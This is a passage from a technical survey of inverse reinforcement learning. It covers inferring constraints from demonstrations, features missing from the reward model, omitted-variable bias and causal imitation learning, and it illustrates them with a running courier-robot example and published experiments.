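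average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over the current policy's trajectories

Training raises ζ where the demonstrator visits and lowers it where only the policy visits. The policy then learns to earn the stated reward while avoiding what ζ now forbids, and the cycle repeats. Another term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than is needed to fit the data.

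In one test, an agent is meant to go clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it drives onto a golden tile. With only the stated reward, it steps back and forth on one tile. In two other tests, simulated robots earn reward for distance covered. They can move backwards more easily, but the true rules forbid going more than 3 units behind the start. One of the robots, the Ant, has 113 state variables. The method matched the expert's performance in all three tests, and so did a simpler baseline that adds log ζ to the stated reward as a penalty.

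The two methods differed when the researchers transferred the bans learned from the Ant to a robot of another shape with another reward, and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Only agents that used the new method's bans reached expert-level reward. The baseline's bans prevented violations but were apparently so broad that its agents earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules.

Both this network and the greedy algorithm infer prohibitions that apply to single steps, so neither can represent a rule such as "sign in at reception before crossing". *ILCL* (2025) extends the approach to rules about order and timing, written in temporal logic.

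### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

A soft constraint can accommodate the courier's single crossing. It limits the average total cost to a budget α instead of forbidding the cost altogether:

E[total cost] ≤ α

If each crossing counts as 1, a budget of 0 bans crossings, and a budget of 0.1 allows one crossing in ten runs, as in the log.

The usual way to find the best policy within a budget is to penalize each unit of the budget used by an amount λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust λ until the policy just stays within the budget. For the courier with β equal to 1, the multiplier is 4.2 minutes, the same as the estimated penalty. If the detour took 12 minutes, a fixed penalty of 4.2 minutes would no longer deter the courier, but under the budget the multiplier would rise to 10.2 minutes and crossings would stay at one in ten.

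If the crossing on the tenth run was a mistake, though, a robot with a budget of 0.1 would deliberately repeat it once in every ten deliveries.

### Safe behaviour without a known reward

All these methods assume that the analyst knows what the demonstrators wanted apart from the rules. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its demonstrators have different, unknown goals but all keep within the same budgets, like drivers going to different places under the same traffic rules.

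The method relies on averaging. If every cost is linear in the features and two policies stay within every budget, any mixture of them does too. Suppose one safe courier averages no crossings and 2 trips past the library per run, and another averages 0.2 crossings and no trips past the library. A robot that averages 0.1 crossings and 1 trip past the library is then certainly safe. A robot that averages 0.2 crossings and 2 trips might not be, because the true rule could limit the total disturbance from crossings and trips, and each courier might already be at that limit.

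The safe set consists of all policies whose expected feature counts are a weighted average of the demonstrators' counts. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The demonstrators must be safe but need not be optimal. If they also act optimally for sufficiently varied goals, the reward lost by staying within this set shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate.

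In simulated driving at a four-way junction, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high reward. Its policies stayed safe even when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns and the new task was to go straight. When the optimiser could not find a policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward.

### Whether a penalty would do as well

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the family that began with Anwar and colleagues' method, searches for a cost function c, a price λ and a policy π, each search nested inside another:

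max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here r is the known reward, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π. The multiplier λ and the cost function c appear only as the product λc. If the allowed cost functions include every positive multiple of each member, a search over c alone already covers every value of λc. Searching for λ is then redundant, and the problem reduces to ordinary IRL with a known reward and an unknown penalty.

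Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on where the robot could go. They counted reward only up to the first violation in each episode. Their plain penalty method led to violations less often than MECL, a standard method that searches separately for how heavily to penalise violations, and earned similar or higher reward. A version with several changes to stabilise training did better than MECL on nearly every measure of violations and reward.

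For one robot, Hugessen and colleagues also trained on sets of demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent broke the rule. The improved penalty method and MECL both kept violations near zero, and the penalty method earned significantly more reward only in the 20 per cent case. An older penalty method, GACL, earned no reward in any of the three. Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that penalties are always better, because results varied widely between training runs and the two main methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

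Lindner and colleagues had already identified a case in which penalties fail. A courier who always does what is best within a budget of 0.1 crossings per run will cross in exactly one run in ten when the detour adds 2 minutes. A fixed penalty can make that mixture optimal only if the two routes score the same, which requires a penalty of 2. But then crossing every time is also optimal, so a robot that maximises this reward may break the budget. On another job, where the detour adds 8 minutes, the penalty would have to be 8, so no single penalty explains the courier's behaviour on both jobs. This argument applies to budgets; under an absolute ban, any penalty above 8 would explain both jobs, though it might be too small for a third job with a longer detour.

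In Lindner and colleagues' grid-world experiments, which limited how often an agent could visit certain cells, none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even the one that knew every demonstrator's reward and had to learn only a shared penalty. In the driving simulation, IRL usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was the wrong size for the new task.

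Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches mathematically in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their upper bound on the data needed to learn a penalty is about (1 − γ)² times the bound for a cost, where γ is the discount factor, or about a hundredth when γ is 0.9. But a change in the reward or in how the environment works can cancel a learned penalty, while a learned cost reapplied as a constraint keeps the policy safe wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap.

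For example, if the courier always takes the best route, a penalty of 3 minutes explains ten detours out of ten, but a robot with that penalty would cross if the detour took 12 minutes. With a budget of zero, any positive cost forbids crossing in both cases.

Hugessen and colleagues offer a way to avoid transferring a penalty of the wrong size. The function their method learns differs from a constraint only in scale, so an analyst can learn it as a penalty and then impose it as a constraint on the new task, with a newly calculated weight. This does not help if the function penalizes the wrong things, as the baseline's did in Anwar and colleagues' transfer tests. That baseline was an older penalty method, and Hugessen and colleagues' main experiments do not include transfer, so it remains open whether their improvements would fix the problem.

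The older method is still competitive on the task it was trained for. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests a learner based on the mathematical conditions that any optimum under constraints must satisfy. On a simulated running robot, it broke the rules less often and earned more reward than MECL, but did only about as well as GACL. The learner used only the initial demonstrations, while the other methods could also gather data from the environment. The paper presents the test as a check on one component, not the full method.

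*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) also identifies a problem with transferring learned bans from one system to another. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. For a car heading towards a wall, it includes the states in which the car is too fast and too close to stop. A careful driver avoids those states as well as the wall, so a learner may ban them all. How far the tube extends depends on how quickly the vehicle can stop, so a ban learned from a car would let a heavy lorry get too close to the wall.

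## When no feature represents the missing variable

The estimates so far attach a penalty or a ban to courtyard crossings, which the robot's software can count. But the courier may go round the courtyard only to avoid disturbing people who sit there. These people may appear in the robot's camera images, but no feature counts them. IRL then either puts the penalty on another feature that tends to accompany the people, or treats the detours as noise.

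### A correlated feature takes the blame

Suppose the software has two features, minutes and stretches of paving. The courtyard is paved, and the way round follows a gravel path. The true reward is −1 per minute and −4.2 for disturbing people. At this site, every run that disturbs people crosses paving, so the software now infers a penalty of 4.2 for paving from the same ten runs that earlier implied that penalty for crossing the courtyard. This reward matches the courier's nine-to-one split exactly, and further runs at the same site will not reveal the mistake.

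At a second site, the short route crosses an empty paved car park, and the long route crosses a lawn where people are eating lunch.

| Route at the second site | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty car park, 4 minutes | −4 | −8.2 |
| Occupied lawn, 6 minutes | −10.2 | −6 |

The robot drives across the lawn and loses 6.2 points of true reward. With the uncorrected stated reward, it would have driven through the car park, so attaching the correction to the wrong feature did more harm than making no correction.

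Similar mistakes occur in trained agents. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy answers and a partial view of the state made such errors worse in rewards learned from comparisons. Policies trained on the faulty rewards moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

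Demonstrations from the second site would expose the error. A courier with the true reward and a β of 1 would take the car park on nearly every run, say ten out of ten. Each site has a 4-minute route with paving and a 6-minute route without it, so the two are identical in the features the learner measures, yet the courier avoids the paving at one site and uses it at the other. The best-fitting paving penalty for all 20 runs is 1.8 minutes, which makes every choice close to 50/50 and gives the log a probability of about one in a million. A penalty of 4.2 for disturbing people would make the log about 36,000 times as probable, but the learner has no feature for disturbing people.

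### Low beta as a warning

When the available features explain the behaviour badly, an adjustable β falls, as it did to zero when minutes alone had to explain the courier's log. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a test. Their robot calculates a joint posterior over the weights θ and β, and doubts its features if

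argmax_β P(β | θ, D) < ε for every weighting θ

The most probable β is below a threshold ε for every weight vector the robot tries. The weight vectors must all have the same norm, because only the product of β and the weights matters.

The warning also depends on the range of weights allowed. A weight of +1 on minutes, which describes a courier who tries to waste time, would fit the log perfectly and prevent the warning, so the analyst has to rule it out first. Bobu and colleagues likewise allowed no negative weights in their robot experiments.

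In one experiment, researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What participants tried to do | Feature available | Result |
|---|---|---|
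| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weighting for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Lowest values of β under every weighting |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, from another starting position | No | High β on the laptop weighting for some demonstrations, low β for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weighting from all 12 |

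When the starting position changed, some participants who steered the cup away from their bodies also kept it clear of the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This repeats the paving error, and β does not reveal it because a correlated feature explains the behaviour well. Other participants took the cup straight past the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

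The table task had the opposite problem: people's demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Under the feature's formula, the best motion lowers the cup immediately and then keeps it just above the table, but most people lowered it gradually. A low β can therefore mean that the model of the person is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature. They also point out that a more flexible set of rewards will include one that fits almost any single demonstration, so the test would then need more varied data.

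The same idea works when someone pushes the arm during a task. The robot finds the smallest push u\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of joints and λ is the cost of effort. If a person pushes straight down to lower the cup, u and u\* are almost equal and β̂ is high. If the person twists the cup upright and lowers it by accident, most of the effort went into something the features don't measure, so β̂ is low and the robot changes its weights less.

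In a study with 12 participants, people corrected either the height or the angle of the cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its final motion significantly closer to the intended one than using a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β. But when the feature was missing, estimating β only kept the robot from learning something false and did not supply the feature.

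### Building the feature from components

The ways of obtaining a new feature differ mainly in what they require from people.

| Source of the feature | What a person provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler components | A list of components, and demonstrations | Cannot express what the components do not distinguish |
| Raw observations | Many varied demonstrations | Picks up whatever happens to accompany the harm |
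| Traces | About ten short movements for each feature, and a correction | Hard to use for abstract or abrupt features |
| A language model | A spoken or written instruction, and demonstrations | Depends on how the model interprets the instruction |

In 2010, Levine and colleagues published FIRL, a method that builds features by combining yes-or-no components such as "outdoors" and "person nearby". According to Arora and Doshi, it starts with no features and repeatedly updates both the reward and the set of features. It fits a regression tree, which groups states with similar rewards by splitting them on one component at a time. Each branch of the tree combines components, as in "outdoors and person nearby", and can serve as a new feature. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that FIRL keeps only part of the tree if this loses little accuracy, and that a later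 Bayesian method also infers how many combined features there should be.

The analyst still has to think of the components, and if none of them detects people, no combination of them will. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this step by generating candidates from polynomials of the state variables. If the learned behaviour matches the demonstrations in the average of a variable and the average of its square, it also matches the variable's spread. Their method then selects candidates by how strongly they correlate with the probability of a trajectory. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also builds candidates from nonlinear functions of the state, using only the states that experts visited, and produces a reward with few features.

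These methods save human effort, but they choose features by how well they explain the demonstrations. If people always sit on paving, "outdoors and on paving" fits the demonstrations just as well as "outdoors and person nearby".

### Raw observations and feature traces

A neural network can also learn the reward directly from raw observations, such as the positions of a robot's joints and the objects around it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with its own method, FERL, in which a person teaches the missing feature separately. When β is low, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

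A network φ gives each state a value between 0 and 1, and training makes φ decrease along each trace. Training treats every pair of states on a trace as a comparison, using the formula for a choice between two trajectories but with φ in place of the reward. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the study, provides 741 comparisons. Training also encourages all the traces to have similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot then adds φ to its features with an initial weight of zero and estimates the weight from the person's original correction.

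The researchers tested FERL on a robot arm that lacked one of three features: distance from a laptop, distance from the table, or distance from a person. They compared it with a neural network that learned a reward from raw observations and the known features, using maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces for FERL and ten demonstrations for the network, even though the demonstrations were longer than the traces. More demonstrations did not consistently reduce the network's error, which suggests that it was fitting details of those particular demonstrations.

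Twelve volunteers then each gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. The rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights in FERL, the volunteers all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. No one has yet tested whether people can teach a feature they care about but have not put into words. Bobu and colleagues also expect difficulty with abstract features such as comfort, and with rules that apply abruptly at a boundary.

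Correlations are a problem here too. Training on positions and orientations together was so difficult that the researchers gave the network only one or the other, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of the missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning a whole reward from scratch. A person teaches each feature, then demonstrates how to combine them.

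A trace can also leave unclear which object matters. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that none of the four models they tested could learn from such traces that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop. One model, which receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, learned roughly the right feature. Two graph networks penalised too wide an area, and FERL did not associate the feature with the laptop.

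The researchers generated all the traces themselves and entered the objects' types and attributes by hand, so the tests do not show how well other people would do. But in the courier example, an analyst could use the idea to separate the effect of the people from that of the paving, by replaying the same route across the courtyard with the people sitting elsewhere. If the courier no longer objects, the paving was not the problem.

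### Features proposed by a language model

The courier could also tell the robot not to disturb people. A language model can turn such a remark into a feature, and demonstrations can then determine its weight. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) presents ALGAE, in which the language model names a missing feature, IRL estimates the weights, and the cycle repeats. The method works only if the behaviour the language model predicts matches the behaviour the person wants, so it could fail when a preference is unusual.

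Adding features is not always enough. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which can make three changes after a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!":

- If the existing features do not cover the complaint, the language model names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
- If the intention seems broader, it extends the feature, for example to all electronic devices.
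- It removes features that now seem irrelevant.

Maximum-entropy IRL then estimates the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses the remark only to decide which features matter, not how much.

In simulated grid worlds, the researchers scored behaviour from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem and 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The paper reports that FLEX consistently outperformed the alternatives across its experiments, which included a real robot and people's own spoken corrections.

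For the courier robot, "Don't disturb the people having lunch" might first produce a feature for people who are eating. Extending it to anyone sitting outdoors would probably be right, but extending it to all pedestrians could make every route unacceptable. FLEX also relies on object descriptions that its code can refer to, so it could not count people unless the robot's vision software labelled them.

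FLEX assumes that someone sees the bad route and complains. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot starts the exchange. It looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, assuming that people keep a feature steady when they deliberately control it. It then says in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them. This recovered the reward better than random questions did, but the robot can ask only about features it already has.

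*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to guide a network that learns from raw observations. In its task, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug, and 19 numbers describe the state. A language model reads the person's instruction and marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalises any resulting change in the reward. In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked poorly, probably because the language model sometimes marked useful numbers as irrelevant.

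Masked IRL can also use a demonstration to interpret an unclear instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. Of the numbers the model marked as relevant, 53 per cent were relevant when the instructions were unclear, 71 per cent after clarification, and 79 per cent when the instructions were clear from the start. The researchers trained the reward on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so their reported results for that reward are probably somewhat optimistic.

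On a real robot, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Trajectories chosen with the learned reward lost 44.8 per cent less true reward than those chosen with the comparison method. The loss fell by 59.4 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct markings, so the language model's mistakes noticeably increased the loss.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses expert demonstrations and random behaviour instead of instructions. A language model examines both and writes several reward functions as computer programs. The method scores each program by how well it distinguishes expert states from others, as in adversarial IRL, and the language model revises the better programs after seeing examples they misclassified. Policies trained on the current best program then supply further examples.

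On four simulated walking robots, GRACE's results were close to those of established imitation methods. With one of two language models, GRACE averaged 6,085 on a four-legged robot, compared with 5,521 for GAIL, an adversarial imitation method trained on 200 demonstrations. On a humanoid robot, GAIL scored higher, 6,521 to 5,921. GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls per task to recover a reward.

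GRACE's scoring would not distinguish a reward program that penalises paving from one that penalises disturbing people if the two always occurred together in the examples. But because the reward is a program, someone who knows the courier could read the code, see "paving", and ask whether it belongs there.

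## When the demonstrator saw something the record leaves out

Someone who thinks to look for a feature such as the presence of people can extract it from camera images that show them, but not from a log of routes and times. Suppose children play in the courtyard on half the days. The courier looks through the gate before each run and crosses only if the children aren't there, otherwise going round. The log records crossings on half the runs and detours on the other half, but not whether children were there.

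An analyst who uses this log to estimate a fixed penalty for crossing will get 2 minutes. With a penalty of c, the odds of going round are exp(β(c − 2)). An even split means odds of 1, so c must be 2 for any positive β. Crossing then scores −6, the same as going round, so a robot with this reward is indifferent between them. If it tosses a coin, it crosses on half its runs. Children are in the courtyard on half of those, so the robot meets them on a quarter of its runs, while the courier met them on none.

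The robot matches the courier on every measure in the log, since both average 5 minutes and half a crossing per run. But the true reward also depends on meetings with children. If each meeting lowers the reward by h, the robot averages h/4 less reward per run than the courier. The log does not determine h, because a careful courier would make the same choices for any h above 2. If h is above 4, a robot that can't see the children should always go round.

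The estimated penalty depends on how often the children are in the courtyard, and hardly at all on how much disturbing them matters. If they are there on a share p of the days, the estimate is 2 + ln(p/(1 − p))/β. With β equal to 1, the estimate is 4.2 minutes if they play there nine days in ten, which would also explain the original ten-run log. If they play there one day in ten, it is −0.2 minutes, so the courier appears to slightly like crossing the courtyard. More runs make these estimates more precise but don't bring them closer to h.

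### Omitted-variable bias

Regression has the same problem, and there a simple formula gives the size of the error. Suppose an analyst wants to know how an outcome Y changes with a variable D, and ought to allow for a third variable Z that nobody recorded. The coefficient from a regression without Z is

τ_without = τ + γδ

where τ is the coefficient the analyst would have found with Z included. The number γ is the difference in Y that goes with a one-unit difference in Z when D stays the same, and δ is the average difference in Z that goes with a one-unit difference in D. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the error, γδ, as the missing variable's "impact times its imbalance".

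Suppose the log also contains the weather. Over 100 days, 50 are sunny and 50 are dull, and the children are out on 40 of the sunny days and 10 of the dull ones. The courier reacts only to the children, so the effect of sunshine, τ, is 0 and the effect of children, γ, is 1. The imbalance δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A regression of detours on weather alone therefore estimates that sunshine raises the detour rate by 60 percentage points.

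IRL makes the same mistake. With β at 1, it infers a penalty of 3.4 minutes for crossing on sunny days and 0.6 minutes on dull days. A robot with this reward goes round when it is sunny and crosses when it is dull, so it meets the children on 10 days in 100 instead of 25. But if the children play outside every day during the school holidays, the robot will meet them on every dull day.

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher than uninjured people on a 0-to-1 scale of pro-peace attitudes. Location might explain this result if people in village centres were injured more often and already had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, attitudes there would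 have to differ from those in the periphery by about 0.4 to explain the whole result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether such a large difference is plausible.

When a variable has no natural unit, Cinelli and Hazlett measure its strength by the share of variation it explains. Their robustness value is

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f² = R²/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in Y that D explains after allowing for the other recorded variables. An unrecorded variable that explains less than RV of the remaining variation in both D and Y cannot reduce the coefficient to zero. In the weather example, R² is 0.36 and RV is 0.52.

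The children explain (statistically, not causally) only 36 per cent of the variation in the weather, but all the variation in routes that the weather does not explain. The robustness value does not rule out such a lopsided case. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore also consider a missing variable that explains all the remaining variation in Y, and show that it removes the effect if it explains a share R² of the variation in D. The children just reach that threshold. A larger sample would not make the conclusion any safer, because the thresholds depend on shares of variation and not on the number of days.

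These formulas require a measured outcome, but in IRL the true reward is not in the data. One hidden fact may also affect a long series of choices.

### The smallest perturbation that makes the choices optimal

Benac and colleagues carry the idea of sensitivity analysis over to sequences of decisions with a method called Minimum-Perturbation IRL (MP-IRL). In their hospital example, where the dataset omits the low blood pressure that leads doctors to give a quarter of patients treatment A instead of B, MP-IRL assumes that the doctors chose well and looks for the least extra information that would make their choices optimal:

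minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ ‖aₙₜ − π\*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded state in trajectory n at time t, and aₙₜ is the action taken. The vector zₙ represents what the demonstrator knew during that trajectory but the record leaves out. π\* is the optimal policy for the reward, which the method fits at the same time, and ζ is the largest mismatch the analyst will accept between this policy and the actions. If every zₙ is zero, the problem is ordinary IRL, which cannot reduce the mismatch below a certain level. At the other extreme, zₙ could encode the whole sequence of actions and so fit any behaviour. The minimisation favours a smaller zₙ that still keeps the mismatch within ζ.

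The size of zₙ means nothing until the analyst restricts how it enters the reward. Suppose z is a single number that marks patients with low blood pressure, and the reward for treatment A includes a term φz. A z of 1 with a φ of 3 gives exactly the same reward as a z of 0.001 with a φ of 3,000. The doctors' choices are equally well explained, but the apparent amount of missing information has fallen by a factor of a thousand. Benac and colleagues remove this freedom by writing the reward as

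r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The base reward r̄ is the same for all trajectories. Each κ is a bump over the recorded states that equals 1 at its centre μₖ and falls towards zero with distance. The coefficient zₙ,ₖ,ₐ sets how much bump k raises or lowers the reward for action a in trajectory n. Because every bump has a height of 1, the sum of the absolute coefficients measures how far the reward has to change. The method counts this sum once per trajectory instead of once per step, because one fact about a patient may affect many decisions.

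MP-IRL fits the reward in two phases:

1. It sets every zₙ to zero and runs ordinary IRL to find the base reward.
2. It freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients and the positions of the bumps, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

Freezing the base reward leaves zₙ to explain only what the recorded variables could not. But the second phase also retrains the network that estimates each action's long-run value, and this network could learn to copy the demonstrators without using zₙ. To prevent this, Benac and colleagues add one term that ties the estimated values to the reward and another that keeps the values when zₙ is zero close to those from the first phase.

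The size of the second phase's changes to the reward depends on the temperature. In the hospital example, each patient can be counted as a single decision. At the temperature of 0.3 that Benac and colleagues use (a β of about 3.3), the first phase gives B a lead of 0.33 over A, which predicts B for 75 per cent of patients. If the analyst wants the model to give each patient's actual treatment a probability of 95 per cent, the second phase has to raise the reward for A by 1.21 for every patient with low blood pressure and the reward for B by 0.55 for everyone else, an average of 0.72. At a temperature of 1, fitting the same choices equally well would require an average increase of 2.4. Benac and colleagues therefore keep the temperature fixed whenever they compare sizes.

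The fitted coefficients separate the patients into two groups but do not show that the groups differ in blood pressure. Similarly, they would separate the courier's days into two kinds without showing that children are the difference.

### What the perturbation sizes show

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive care records. Accuracy is the percentage of the demonstrators' actions that the fitted policy matches. For navigation, it counts only actions taken where a hidden fact determines the right direction.

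| Task | What the learner could see | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy of MP-IRL | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | Position | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
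| Cancer simulator | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the simplest navigation task, an agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a fact that only the demonstrator knows. The other two tasks add a second turn, which depends on the same hidden fact in one task and on a separate one in the other. The perturbation sizes were 1.2, 1.1 and 2.7, which follow the number of hidden facts, not the number of turns. Ordinary IRL was already almost perfect away from the turns, and MP-IRL placed its changes near them. The formula does not guarantee that perturbation size will follow the number of hidden facts,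 because two distant places that both need a change in reward may need separate coefficients even when the same hidden fact explains both.

The cancer simulator requires a decision about chemotherapy each month for up to 30 months. Time alone predicts most of the treatment, and the perturbation grew as the researchers hid more of the other variables. When only time was available, ordinary IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and MP-IRL made large changes near those months. An analyst could use a pattern like this to decide which part of a treatment history to investigate.

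The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors decided whether to give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Adding weak predictors to time hardly changed the size of z, but using all the recorded variables reduced it from 13.66 to 5.63. This supports the claim that the size of z depends on how relevant the recorded variables are to the decisions, rather than how many there are. Benac and colleagues suggest that the remaining 5.63 may reflect things doctors notice at the bedside but don't record. It could equally reflect differences in doctors' habits, since a habit that affects decisions during a stay would require the same kind of coefficient.

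The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than the sizes. The paper describes no held-out data, and the method fits zₙ to the actions in the same trajectory it then tries to match. It couldn't predict a new patient's treatment this way, because that patient's zₙ is unknown until the doctors have acted. In the intensive-care experiment, 30 bumps and four possible actions give each stay 120 coefficients, but the average stay has only about 60 decisions. The penalty pushes many coefficients towards zero, but a model this flexible should still fit well. Benac and colleagues compare its 90 per cent with the 50 to 60 per cent that earlier methods achieved on the same task, though the two are probably not directly comparable. They also used one set of demonstrations per experiment and give no error bars, so it's hard to know how much the sizes would vary.

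This inference assumes that the demonstrators were close to optimal. A courier who chose by tossing a coin could leave the same log as the courier who looks for children, and MP-IRL would then fit the same coefficients to both. The size measures the least information that must be missing if the choices were good, but noise or bias could explain the choices instead. Benac and colleagues recommend treating a large size as a warning to improve the data collection or be cautious about later results. They expect the bumps to work less well when the recorded state has many dimensions.

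### When hidden variables still permit imitation

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses causal graphs to determine whether a robot could do as well as the demonstrator without seeing the hidden variable, when we know how that variable affects the rest of the situation. In these graphs, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second.

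One example uses drone film of motorway traffic. The film shows the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide whether to accelerate. In a simplified version, the position and the tail light each take the value 0 or 1 at random, and the driver earns 1 for the action that suits the combination and 0 otherwise. The driver always chooses correctly. An imitator that copies how often drivers took each action in each position earns 0.5 on average, however much film it learns from.

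Copying works if the hidden variable affects the reward only through the action, and can fail otherwise. It works for a courier who goes round whenever a favourite song is playing, to hear the end of it. It can fail for the courier who goes round to avoid children, because their presence also affects the reward directly.

| Arrows in the graph | Can a robot that sees only the log match the courier's reward? |
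|---|---|
| children → route, children → reward, route → reward | No |
| song → route, route → reward | Yes |

In the second graph, the employer's reward depends on the route but not on the song. A robot that goes round as often as the courier, but on randomly chosen days, earns the same average reward. In the first graph, the average reward also depends on which days the robot goes round. The motorway example changes in the same way if the tail light affects the driver but not the reward.

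The general test is what Zhang and colleagues call the π-backdoor criterion. It is met if, after the arrows leaving the action are deleted from the graph, holding some set of recorded variables fixed leaves no connection between the action and the reward. The imitator can then match the expert by copying how often the expert took each action for each value of those variables. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if no such set exists, the graph and the demonstrations do not guarantee success in every environment that fits the graph.

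A log can pass this test without recording the children. Suppose the courier never looks through the gate but follows a sign that the school puts out when the children are playing. The children then affect the route only through the sign. If the log records the sign, a robot that can read it can copy the courier's choices whether or not the sign is out.

Adding a recorded variable can also make imitation worse. In one experiment, the tail light and the weather both affected the braking of a car on the left, and the weather also affected the reward. Among moments with the same braking, the tail light and the weather become statistically related, which newly connects the driver's action to the reward. An imitator that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018. When it also used the braking, the distance rose to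 0.2937.

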